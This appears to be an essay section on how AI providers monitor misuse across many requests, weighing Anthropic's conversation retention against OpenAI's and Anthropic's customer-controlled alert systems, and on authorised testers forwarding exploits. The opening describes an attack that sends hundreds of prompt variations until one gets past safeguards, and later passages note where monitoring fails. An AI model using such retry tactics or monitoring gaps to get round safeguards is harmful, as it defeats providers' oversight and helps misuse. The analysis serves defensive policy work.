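Some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. A system that discards each request after checking it can't detect this pattern.

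This is why Anthropic has its 30-day retention rule. Its employees can't routinely read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations flagged by automated systems, and each time they do, it is logged in a record they can't alter. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the policy to be unpopular and possibly bad for business, but considered it essential.

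Customers have good reasons to object to having their conversations stored and reviewed. Banks and law firms handle information that they may not be allowed to show an outside reviewer, and a security team's prompts may describe unfixed flaws. Retention protects customers against some attackers, but it also creates a store of conversations that others may try to steal.

Both companies have since looked for ways to monitor conversations without reading them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations. The text stays in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of an alert but not the conversation. However, it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse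 material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, and Anthropic's automated monitoring sends them its alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud company bills for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer also has to find people to handle the alerts.

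Sending alerts to the customer works well against stolen credentials, because the customer can quickly ask an employee whether they made a strange request. It works poorly when the customer is the attacker, unless Anthropic can also act on the alert. OpenAI can use its limited signal to suspend such a customer, but false alarms will be harder to recognise without the conversation. Customers can share the conversation when they appeal.

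Technology can provide some assurance that nobody is secretly reading the data. Tetali, who works on privacy systems at OpenAI, discusses two such technologies in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing protects data while a machine processes it, and remote attestation lets outsiders check what software the machine is running. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An update changes the software that the customer has checked.

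Monitoring across requests is justified for the most dangerous tiers, where one stolen account can do great harm. This monitoring doesn't require the provider to have routine access to every conversation. It is better to store conversations under the customer's control, as long as the provider still receives enough information to suspend an account in a serious case.

### Authorised users who pass answers on

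Even when all of these controls work correctly, they don't stop an approved tester from requesting an exploit and emailing it to someone who isn't approved. The recipient never contacts the provider's server, so the provider has no request to refuse. The same applies if someone threatens or bribes the tester into sharing the exploit.

Providers prohibit some kinds of sharing by contract. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak customers to resell access or forward outsiders' requests, and Anthropic may remove a customer from its programme for serving clients without approval. These rules deter companies that value their access. They are hard to enforce if a customer forwards an outsider's request under its own credentials, because the request looks like the customer's own.

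Monitoring may reveal an account that makes far more requests than one team could use. Limits on users and requests can also reduce how much one person can pass on. If the provider discovers the sharing, it can close the account, but people who already have the exploit can keep using it until the software's owner fixes the flaw.
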